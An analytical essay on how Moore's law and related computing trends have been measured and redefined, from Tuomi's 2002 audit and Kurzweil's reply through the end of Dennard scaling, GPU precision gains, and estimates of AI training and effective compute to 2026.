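Tuomi's 2002 paper tested the popular versions of Moore's law against data and concluded that the law "never was valid". The test required a rule for dating chips. Memory chips with 16 kilobits date from 1976 if judged by availability, but from 1983 if judged by the volume shipped. At the two-year rate, that seven-year difference is three and a half doublings, or a factor of 11. Most charts of Moore's law don't specify which date they use, so a chart maker can make the trend look straighter by choosing the dates that fit best.

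For transistors, Tuomi began with the end points of Intel's series, 2,250 in 1971 and 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months from the first figure would give about 1.5 billion by 2000, roughly 35 times too many. Doubling every two years gives about 52 million, 24 percent too high. The two-year rule was furthest off around 1997, when it predicted two and a half times as many transistors as the Pentium II had, but even then the chip was only about two and a half years behind schedule, and most of the gap closed within three years.

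Tuomi also fitted separate trends to different periods. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors, about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and about every 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The apparent slowdown depends on which chips he included. Unlike most such charts, his covered every processor Intel released in the period, and Intel kept releasing new versions of old designs. For the period with the 33-month doubling time, he gives counts of 275,000 transistors in 1988 and 1.4 million at the end of 1992, which imply a doubling every 20 to 26 months. The slower trend describes Intel's whole product range, while Moore's 1975 forecast was about the most complex chips.

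His point about memory is stronger. Processors increasingly included their own cache, a small, fast memory that packs transistors more densely than logic does. A 300-megahertz Celeron processor that Intel introduced in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors. A second version came out a couple of months later with 19 million, and the added transistors were cache. A cache speeds up a processor, but nobody would expect it to make the processor two and a half times as fast. The late jump that returned the count to the two-year line therefore came partly from a change in what the transistors did.

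Speed was harder to check, because none of the available measures kept its meaning. An early PC processor, the Intel 8088, needed about 12 clock cycles per instruction, while processors around 2000 could complete three or more instructions per cycle. Clock speed doesn't reflect this 36-fold difference. The standard test programs would have been a better guide, but their designers deliberately made each revision incompatible with the last, so the scores don't form one series.

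Tuomi's most important error is in his treatment of prices. Computer prices mean little unless they are adjusted for quality, which statisticians do in two main ways. They can follow the price of one unchanged configuration from year to year, but this misses the gains that come with new models. With the second method, called hedonic, they estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as speed or memory, and use those values to compare different machines. In one study of computer processors from 1972 to 1984, the hedonic method showed prices falling 19.2 percent a year, while matched configurations showed them falling 8.5 percent.

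Tuomi converted such rates into halving times as if a 41 percent fall in price let the same money buy 41 percent more computing. It buys 69 percent more, because when the price falls from 100 to 59, the same money buys 100/59 as much. The table gives his halving times next to the correct ones. He did not convert the figures for chips.

| Product and period | Price fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
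|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000 (different method) | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |
| Memory chips, 1974–1979 | 41% | – | 16 months |
| Memory chips, 1980–1985 | 37% | – | 18 months |
| Memory chips, 1986–1996 | 19% | – | 39 months |
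| Microprocessors, 1985–1996 | 35% | – | 19 months |

Tuomi concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that the price of computing halved every 18 months. Over the long run he was right. Across the three desktop periods, which span 23 years, computing per dollar grew about 1,500-fold, whereas doubling every 18 months would have multiplied it by about 41,000. Prices did fall that fast in some shorter periods. His own best-known source supports a slightly faster rate for desktop computers in the late 1990s, and memory chips matched or beat the 18-month rate from 1974 to 1985.

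The two estimates for personal computers in the late 1990s, 16 and 45 months, show how much the result depends on the method. Other methods that Tuomi cites for those years give results ranging from price falls of more than 30 percent a year to price increases. These results vary too widely for anyone to have used price data to establish whether the doubling time was 18 months or 24.

How much this matters depends on what the law is used for. Someone deciding in 1985 whether cheap personal computers would be common by 2000 needed only a rough growth rate. Any version of the law would have done, and it mattered little that growth sped up and slowed down along the way. Tuomi concedes that long-range planners had often done well by treating processing capacity as "essentially free". The audit is damaging for statisticians who adjust national output for computer quality. They need far more precision,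 since an error of a few percentage points a year compounds.

Even a sympathetic reader of the audit could mix up versions of the law. A month later, Tweney told business readers in *Does Moore's Law still hold true?* that processor power had doubled about every three years "instead of every two". This compared the doubling time of speed ratings with the one Moore had forecast for components.

### Kurzweil's reply

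Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts accelerating technological change, defended exponential growth against Tuomi in 2003. He relied on quality-adjusted prices and on his own series, which began long before the chip. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* plotted 49 machines by the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. They ranged from electromechanical calculators, through machines built with relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, to machines with integrated circuits. He estimated that the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the end of the century.

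In Kurzweil's account, Moore's law is the fifth stretch of a longer trend, so he openly changed the measure from transistor counts to how much arithmetic a machine does for the money. The new measure has the advantage of covering machines that have no transistors, such as relay machines. Because it doesn't depend on chips, it is the right kind of measure for asking whether computing will keep getting cheaper after chips reach their limits.

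The machines in the series are hard to compare because they range from a device that could do little more than add to a processor that runs any program. Tuomi's objection to counting instructions therefore applies more strongly here than it does to two decades of Intel chips. Costs are also hard to compare, because early computers were sold whole to governments and large firms, and nobody could buy a thousandth of one for a thousandth of the price. Kurzweil also chose his 49 machines from a much larger number, and a different selection could give a different curve.

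These problems undermine his claim that growth accelerated, but not his finding of long-run growth. His rates imply at least 37 doublings between 1910 and 1998. Overrating or underrating one early machine tenfold would change that total by 3.3 doublings, or less than a tenth. But his rate implies only eight doublings between 1950 and 1966, so a tenfold error at one end of that period would change the doubling time from 24 months to either 17 or 41. His claim that the doubling time fell from three years to two therefore depends on conversions that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

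The price data don't confirm his latest rate either. Doubling every year means that prices halve every year, and the fastest multi-year fall in the table is 41 percent a year. Prices fell faster in some single years, such as 1995, when microprocessor prices fell 66 percent, but in 1988 they fell only 12 percent. Some of the difference may be real, because a price index for whole computers includes parts that improved more slowly than processors did. Even then, quality-adjusted prices support Kurzweil's general claim of exponential growth but not his figure for its speed.

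Kurzweil and Tuomi disagreed less about whether there was a single exponential than their dispute suggests. Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lists a doubling time of 2 years for the number of transistors in Intel's processors and 1.8 years for the processors' speed, and a halving time of 1.6 years for the price of a transistor. These are separate trends with different rates, as Tuomi had argued, although Kurzweil found them all regular and fast.

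His case for the future also relies on new technologies taking over when old ones reach their limits. The series contains four such transitions, all of which he identified afterwards. They are evidence that a successor can arrive in time, but they don't establish how likely the next one is.

Neither man's data measured what the extra computing was worth to its users. The economist Robert Gordon suggested in 2000 that computer prices had fallen so fast partly because each further improvement was worth less to buyers, who would have stopped upgrading if prices had not dropped. A chart of calculations per dollar cannot be used to test that suggestion. Tuomi found Gordon's argument important and added that much of the new capacity went into running more complex software.

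## Since 2004: the end of Dennard scaling and the measures that followed

Intel's Pentium 4 reached its top speed, 3.8 gigahertz, in 2004. In January 2011 Intel released the Sandy Bridge family of processors. Shimpi (2011), in *The Sandy Bridge Review*, reported that the top model could also reach 3.8 gigahertz, but only by switching off three of its four cores, each of which is a complete processor. The first Pentium 4, from 2000, had 42 million transistors, and the new chip had 995 million. Transistor counts had kept doubling about every 27 months, while clock speed had not risen for more than six years.

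### Why the voltage stopped falling

Under Dennard's rules, the voltage has to fall as the transistor shrinks. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a level called the threshold voltage, and it switches faster when the supply voltage is further above that level. Engineers who lowered the supply voltage therefore had to lower the threshold too, or accept slower chips.

But a transistor below its threshold is never completely off. A few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get through, and their number rises exponentially as the threshold falls:

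$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_T/S}.$$

Here V_T is the threshold voltage, and S is the drop in threshold voltage that increases leakage current tenfold. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) puts S at about 100 millivolts in a hot chip. The lower limit of S depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce that limit. If a generation with k = 1.4 lowers the threshold from 300 millivolts to 214, each transistor leaks about seven times as much as it did at 300 millivolts, and after a second generation about 30 times as much.

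For decades the leakage was so small that such multiples didn't matter. Dennard and colleagues place the turning point at the 90-nanometre generation, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts. By then, leakage was so large that lowering both voltages again would have raised the total power needed for a given speed. Horowitz and colleagues add that designers accepted much of this leakage on purpose, because a chip uses the least power overall when leakage is about 30 percent of the power spent on switching. Synopsys (2008), a maker of chip-design software, presented roadmap figures for the two generations after 90 nanometres. Voltage would fall by 25 percent instead of the 50 percent in Dennard's rules, and leakage current would still rise about ninefold.

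With a fixed voltage, the number of circuits per area still rises by k², but the energy per switching falls only by k. At a clock frequency f, power per area therefore follows

$$\frac{P}{A} \propto k^2 \cdot \frac{1}{k} \cdot f = k f.$$

| One generation, k = 1.4 | Voltage shrinks, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits per area | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
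| Energy per switching | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Power per area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Power per area after two generations | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

(The older theory's figure of 2.7 assumes that the clock rises by k². Dennard and colleagues assume only k, since other losses in very small transistors cancel the rest.)

A 100-watt processor of constant size would have needed almost 400 watts after two generations of rising clock speed, not counting leakage. Even at a constant clock speed, its power would have doubled, so designers had to save energy elsewhere, for example by switching off idle parts. They also replaced one fast core with several slower ones. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units running at half speed do the same work as one at full speed with less energy, as long as the work can be divided. According to a later industry roadmap, reported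 by EDACafe (2020), transistors could easily have run circuits at tens of gigahertz. The industry had to choose between raising the frequency and adding transistors, and it chose to add transistors.

### What stalled and what continued

| Measure | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | Doubling every 26 months | 3.8 GHz in 2004 and 2011, 6.2 GHz in short bursts in 2024 |
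| Speed of a single thread | Up 52% a year, 1986–2003 | Up 23% a year to 2011, 12% to 2015, then 3.5% |
| Transistors per chip | Doubling every 28 months | 1.17 billion in 2010, 16 billion by the early 2020s |
| Energy per switching, in theory | Halving every 16 months | Halving every 48 months |
| Cost per transistor | Falling about 25% a year | Falling more slowly, then rising on the newest processes |

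The standard textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson gives growth rates for the performance of a single thread, a sequence of instructions that a processor has to carry out in order. The doubling time was 20 months before 2003, then 40 months, then 6 years, and finally 20 years. Clock speed therefore exaggerates the stall at first, because designers found ways to do more in each cycle. Shimpi found that Sandy Bridge gave 10 to 50 percent more performance than the same money had bought a year earlier.

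The evidence on cost is mixed. In 2017 Intel said that transistors made with its coming 10-nanometre process would be cheaper than earlier ones, despite widespread talk that costs had stopped falling (an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Intel Finds Moore's Law's Next Step At 10 Nanometers*). A few years later Kressel wrote that the difficulty of printing such small features was raising unit costs, so only products with high sales or extreme demands could justify the newest chips.

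Before 2004, people could expect an ordinary program to run much faster on a chip with twice as many transistors. Afterwards, much of the gain was available only to programs that could be split into parts that ran in parallel. Transistor count still measured the same thing, but it decoupled from single-thread speed, which increased far less with each doubling.

### Forecasts of clock speed

In a November 1996 speech that Intel later summarised, Andrew Grove, its chief executive, predicted what the microprocessor of 2011 would be like. Intel released Sandy Bridge in the first days of 2011.

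| | Grove's forecast for 2011 | Sandy Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1 billion | 995 million |
| Highest clock frequency | 10 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| Width of the chip | 1.8 inches | About 0.6 inches |

The forecast transistor count was off by half a percent after 14 years, while the forecast clock frequency was 2.6 times too high. Grove's listeners had no particular reason to trust one figure more than the other. If anything, Intel's record would have misled them. In 1989 its engineers had overestimated the transistor count for 1996, forecasting 8 million instead of 5.5 million, and underestimated the clock frequency, forecasting 150 megahertz instead of 200.

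They would not have seen this coming from a chart of transistor counts either. Doubling every two years from 42 million transistors in late 2000 gives about 1.07 billion for early 2010, and Intel's six-core desktop processor of that spring had 1.17 billion. The count kept growing at about the same rate after 2004 because heat limited how fast transistors could switch and how many could switch at once, but not how many a manufacturer could fit on a chip.

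Grove's forecast was typical. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, written when the Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz, lists Intel's plans for processors with 400 million transistors running at 10 gigahertz on less than a volt. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, expected 30 gigahertz and 10 billion transistors by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). His 30 gigahertz matches the old trend almost exactly, since the fastest chips then ran at about 2.4 gigahertz and doubling that every 26 months gives roughly 30 by 2010. His transistor count was also much too high, but for a different reason, because it required a doubling nearly every year.

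The industry's shared roadmap had the same problem. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001) projected clock frequencies of 4.0 gigahertz for 2004, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016. These figures looked credible at the time because chip makers were just reaching the 2.1 gigahertz that the 1999 edition had set for 2001 (Design & Reuse, 2001). The 2001 edition projected 19.3 gigahertz for 2013, but Semiconductor Engineering noted that by 2014 commercial processors had not doubled the 3.8 gigahertz of 2004.

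Whether this counts as a failed forecast is debatable, because the roadmap described its numbers as targets and warned that treating them all as sure to happen would be "a serious mistake". *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013), by Andrew Kahng, who helped write the roadmap, explains how the committee chose the later figures. The 2001 edition assumed that clocks would speed up by 17 percent a year. In 2007 the committee accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip and cut the rate to 8 percent, and by 2013 the likely rate was 4 percent. Product frequencies were already visibly flattening in 2007, but members felt that a rate of zero would stall innovation that other parts of the industry needed. So they knowingly published a line steeper than the recent data, which may be sensible for a target but makes the line a poor forecast.

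Readers often missed the difference between measured clock speeds and roadmap targets. For example, the chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* extends measured data for 1976 to 1999 with roadmap targets for 2001 to 2016, according to its source note.

Engineers had long understood the underlying physics. The online investigation *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* found that Dennard's 1974 paper warned that leakage would not scale. A 1995 paper he co-wrote correctly forecast that the problem would stay manageable until 2004. Yet the roadmap did not list power among the limits on clock speed until 2007. Asked for the investigation whether earlier editions had been mistaken or merely ambitious, Dennard answered that he couldn't separate wishful thinking from hard facts, and that "Betting against Moore's Law was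 often a losing game." Engineers had found ways around many earlier limits, so knowing about this one did not establish that it would hold.

Some researchers adjusted quickly. A participant told Berkeley Lab that a group at Berkeley began debating the end of Dennard scaling in 2005 and concluded that parallel computing would spread everywhere because clock speeds had stopped growing exponentially. The group was right, though clock speeds had already stalled when the debate began.

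### Process names

Once manufacturers could no longer use clock speed to sell chips, they had more reason to advertise their processes, the successive generations of manufacturing technology. They label each process with a length in nanometres, but this label never fully described the process. The 2001 roadmap's 130-nanometre generation took its name from half the spacing of lines on memory chips, while processor gates were only 65 nanometres long.

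*Moore's Law, past and future*, an essay on the physics blog Soft Machines, dates the final break between process names and physical lengths to about 2012, when manufacturers began to build transistors as upright fins. It calls the names since then a marketing device and suggests a better measure, the smallest area a transistor can occupy, which is calculated by multiplying the spacing between gates by the spacing between the finest wires. The IEEE's roadmap gives these spacings as 51 and 30 nanometres for the "5 nm" generation, and 45 and 20 for "2 nm". If the names were real lengths, the newer process would fit 6.25 times as many transistors into the same area, but going by the spacings, it fits 1.7 times as many.

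By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. After a slight slowdown, the fins extended the trend for another decade. The "2 nm" process, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2025, confirms that density has levelled off markedly. The 2023 roadmap projects that manufacturers will stack transistors in pairs around 2031 and after that will add more layers without further shrinking.

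A company can also choose a density measure that suits it. In 2017 Intel based its measure on the area of two common logic cells and found that density was still more than doubling every two years. Its engineer Mark Bohr said, "Yes, they've taken longer, but we've taken bigger steps," in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Why Intel Insists Rumors Of The Demise Of Moore's Law Are Greatly Exaggerated*. In the same year Hennessy put the doubling time at about four years, according to Design & Reuse's *Moore's Law's End Reboots Industry*. Bohr's argument depended on the next step arriving on time, but Intel's 10-nanometre process did not reach volume production until 2019. In 2021 the company renamed an improved version of that process "Intel 7", which lowered the number in the name without changing the process itself.

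### Energy efficiency

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations a machine performs per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend known as Koomey's law. The encyclopedia article *Moore's law* notes that Dennard scaling alone produced a similar rate, because performance rose while power stayed the same. Koomey's series also covers machines without chips, so the trend could in principle have survived the end of Dennard scaling. It did, but Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000.

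The most efficient supercomputer on the Green500 list performed 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in November 2013 and 72.7 billion in June 2025, a doubling about every 35 months. The list has used 64-bit arithmetic throughout, so changes in number format did not contribute to this gain.

Energy efficiency has become harder to improve because computing also involves moving data. Shalf (2025), in *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*, explains that transistors use less energy as they shrink, but copper wires don't become more efficient. Moving a number is therefore starting to take more energy than calculating with it. A measure of energy per operation that covers only the arithmetic would overstate progress, as the transistor count did.

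### GPU performance and number formats

Graphics processing units (GPUs) contain thousands of simple arithmetic units and suit problems that divide into many parallel pieces, including neural networks. "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the GPU maker Nvidia, is the claim that GPU performance grows much faster than Moore's law suggests. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the company's GPUs had achieved a thousandfold gain on neural networks in ten years, or a doubling every 12 months. He divided the gain into four factors.

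| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 | 37% |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 10% |

The largest factor is lower precision. A GPU from 2012 typically calculated with 32-bit numbers, while one from 2022 could use 8-bit numbers. The circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so using a quarter of the bits allows 16 times as many multipliers. Without this factor, the gain would have been about 60-fold, a doubling every 20 months. Soft Machines also concludes that smaller transistors account for only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022.

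So the "operation" in operations per second has been redefined. Neural networks often work almost as well with less precise numbers, so for their users most of the gain is real. A climate scientist whose simulation needs 64 bits gets much less of that gain. A number format needs at least one bit, so the saving must eventually run out, as "cleverness" did for Moore in 1975.

Nvidia has already used another part of what remained. It advertised Blackwell, the generation it presented in 2024 and sold widely in 2025, as five times as fast as the H100's generation. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers provides a factor of two, and putting two pieces of silicon in one GPU provides another, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for everything else. In January 2026 Huang announced another fivefold gain for Blackwell's successor, Rubin, with only 1.6 times as many transistors.

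### Packages in place of chips

Blackwell's second piece of silicon also raises its transistor count. The H100 had 80 billion transistors on one piece, and Blackwell has 208 billion on two. Between the two announcements, the count per GPU grew at a rate that doubles it every 17 months, while the count per piece of silicon rose from 80 to 104 billion, a rate that doubles the count every 63 months.

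Both counts are legitimate. Manufacturers join the pieces so closely that software can treat them as one processor, and buyers purchase the whole package as one product. But Moore's 1965 forecast was about fitting more components onto one piece, because that made each component cheaper. Two pieces need about twice as much silicon, so the count per package can keep rising even if the cost per transistor stops falling. Soft Machines makes a similar point about data centres, where buying more chips adds computing power only in proportion to the money spent.

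### Whether the law died or changed

Industry leaders disagree about whether Moore's law still holds. A 2022 SemiAnalysis post, sponsored by an equipment maker, quotes three of them. A TSMC vice president says the law is "not even sick"; Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, expects to match or beat it for a decade; and Huang considers it no longer possible. TSMC and Intel sell manufacturing, while Huang's company sells designs and charges more for each generation, so all three speakers have an interest in their answers.

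According to Soft Machines, Moore's law in its strict sense, exponential growth in transistors per chip, "has run its course", though the looser claim about growing computing power is still arguable. Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concludes in *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) that the law cannot end, because its definition changes as the industry evolves. In *Sustaining Moore's Law with 3D Chips*, he and four colleagues argued that stacked chips and new computer designs could keep the law on its traditional path.

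His account fits the history of the law's earlier changes of meaning well, but each reading would have got some forecasts right. Someone in 2005 who thought the law was dead would have expected single-thread speed to fall far behind its old pace over the next ten years. It rose only about fivefold, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold increase. Someone who held the other reading would have expected engineers to find new uses for more transistors, and the thousandfold gain in GPUs was just beginning. But the first person would have been badly wrong to conclude that computing in general would stagnate, as would the second to conclude that ordinary programs would keep speeding up.

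DeBenedictis reads Moore's law as a law that can't end, so no outcome could prove it wrong, and it gives no number for any particular quantity. In 2014 he was still talking about "Moore's Law Ending" in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014). His forecasts a year later in R&D World (2015) were more useful because they treated each quantity separately and can be checked without deciding what Moore's law means. He expected the industry to get more transistors per chip and per dollar, but he expected energy per transistor to improve too slowly and electricity to become the main cost of supercomputers.

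The definition of "chip" still matters for open forecasts. SemiAnalysis reports that an industry leader confidently predicted in 2022 that a chip would have a trillion transistors by 2030. If "chip" includes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, Cerebras had already passed that mark in 2019. If it means a package, the count has to double about every 30 months from Rubin's 336 billion in 2026. If it means one ordinary piece of silicon, the count has to double more than three times in six years from 104 billion in 2024, which is about three times as fast as the count per piece grew between the H100 and Blackwell.

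## Training compute and effective compute, 2018 to 2026

While a single processor core was getting only slightly faster each year, AI researchers were running more and more processors in parallel. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, meaning how many arithmetic operations it took to adjust a neural network's internal numbers until it performed well. In the largest training runs, training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in total.

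OpenAI counted every addition and multiplication as one operation and gave totals in petaflop/s-days, each about 10²⁰ operations. If a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI calculated the count from the design. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed and the training time, assuming they ran at about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network at the start of the trend line, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be within a factor of two or three, an error of at most about one and a half doublings on a line that spans 18.

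Some of the points on OpenAI's chart are hard to compare. The total for one project on automated network design covers 12,800 trial networks, while for most systems OpenAI counted a single model. For a translation system, it multiplied its estimate by about 32 because the production version was trained on much more data. OpenAI also plotted only famous results that used a lot of compute for their time, so the line is an upper envelope, as Moore's was. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of the line, used about 20,000 times as much in the same year.

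OpenAI compared its trend with Moore's law, but the figures it gave for Moore's law later changed. The original text, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes, gave a doubling time of 18 months, or a 12-fold increase over the same period. A later version gives two years and a sevenfold increase. Two years is closer to Moore's own forecast, but with either figure the two trends are different, because a training run grows whenever someone pays for more chips. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to this and to better ways of using chips in parallel.

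Later estimates of the growth rate are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of leading models grows four to five times a year, doubling every five to six months. The 2018 line rises about 11.5-fold a year. Anyone who extended it for five years while actual growth was 4.5-fold a year would have forecast about 100 times too much compute. OpenAI had suggested only that the trend might last "several more years" and warned that cost would eventually limit it.

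### What counts as compute

Developers now train a language model in several stages, and they also use a lot of compute before and after training.

| Use of compute | What it does | Part of "training compute"? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Teaches the model to predict text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Rewards the model for good answers and finished tasks | Depends on the source |
| Synthetic data | Produces training material with another AI model | Usually not |
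| Experiments | Test new methods before the main run | Usually not |
| Operation | Produces answers for users, sometimes after long reasoning | No |

Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on an estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that training runs account for only about a tenth of a company's research and development compute. Within training, more of the gains now come from the stages after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's own figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from those later stages. Counting only pretraining compute therefore leaves out some of the compute behind those gains.

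In its 2018 count, OpenAI also treated all operations as equal, regardless of precision (the number of bits used to represent each number). But Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, says in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that older Nvidia chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the newer Rubin chips about 4.4 times as many. The same number of operations can therefore take very different amounts of chip time.

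### Effective compute

Researchers also keep finding better network designs, data and training methods, which let them reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute C_eff combines this improvement with the growth in training compute C:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = A \cdot C, \qquad g_{\text{eff}} = g_A + g_C.$$

A is the efficiency multiplier, which equals 1 in a chosen base year, and each g is a growth rate. Researchers can't observe A directly, so they estimate it from how much compute the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model.

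*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates effective compute with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another, with better algorithms, with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company extends the curve of performance against compute for the 2025 algorithms and finds that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. Training compute grew threefold, but effective compute grew tenfold because the new algorithms were about 3.3 times as efficient (10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵).

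Outsiders don't have such curves for the leading companies, so they use public test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score S and related it to training compute F:

$$S = k \ln F + b.$$

Here k is the gain in score from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe and differ in compute, so differences in their scores reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. To gain 0.297 points from compute instead, a developer would have to multiply it by

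$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9.$$

This is the source of the estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. The estimate depends heavily on k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent.

| Model family | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate rose to about ninefold when they followed the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models.

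Ho had published a lower estimate with other colleagues in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues arrive at about 3.5-fold a year by a different method and report that their figure closely matches the 2024 estimate. That estimate left out improvements made after pretraining, whereas the benchmark scores of 2025 include them, so the newer figure uses a broader definition of "algorithmic progress". This redefinition may not explain the whole gap, because Whitfill and colleagues also include those improvements and still get 3.5. Their 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the two results don't conflict statistically. But the difference is large for a forecaster, because over five years 3.5-fold annual gains multiply to about 500 and sixfold gains to about 7,800.

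### Task, scale and base year

The multiplier depends on which measure of performance the models have to match. One such measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the same loss, about 0.904, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Measured by loss, o1 brought no gain in efficiency over GPT-4o. But on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28 at its highest setting. With their k, that difference is equivalent to a 21-fold increase in training compute.

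Part of o1's improvement came from additional compute. OpenAI used extra compute for reinforcement learning when training o1, and the model uses more compute for each answer. Analysts who omit both from their calculations attribute the whole improvement to algorithms.

Some algorithms also help more in larger training runs. Davidson's illustration is "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. In his invented numbers, it improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. In terms of the equation above, new algorithms then raise k as well as b. If the old slope is k and the new one k′, the multiplier grows with the size of the run:

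$$A(F) \propto F^{\,k'/k - 1}.$$

If the slope is only 10 percent steeper, A doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues assume that k stays the same because they lacked the data to test whether it does.

If A depends on scale, the base year matters too. To compare a new model with old algorithms, researchers have to estimate how those algorithms would have performed at a scale that perhaps nobody tried, and an earlier base year requires a longer extrapolation. Researchers can also compare the two by using the new algorithms at the old scale. Davidson supposes that the company trains a model with its 2026 algorithms but only 10²⁵ operations, as in 2025, and that the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it. The efficiency gain is then 2.5 instead of 3.3.

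Both answers are correct, but 3.3 suits forecasts in which training runs keep growing, while 2.5 is better for asking whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Davidson guesses that the bias is small in practice, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months and their training runs don't grow much in between.

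### Anthropic's disclosure

Estimating effective compute also requires each model's training compute, which companies usually keep secret. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities.

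The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so outsiders' estimates weren't too high merely because they counted more stages of training. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations in 2017. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations nine years later used less than 700 times as much. The 2018 line rises by that factor in under three years.

Nesov's correction shows how much compute estimates depend on the unit. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 8-bit numbers. After the disclosure, he considered a count about four times lower. A factor of two came from assuming that Anthropic used half as many chips, and another from assuming 16-bit numbers, which allow only half as many operations on the same hardware. He also pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the largest Claude models could have used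 more than 10²⁶ operations.

The same decoupling is a problem for laws that single out models by their training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that compute tracks frontier progress less well than people expected, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). When Anthropic supported California's AI bill SB 53, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of efficiency gains.

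### Perplexity as a yardstick

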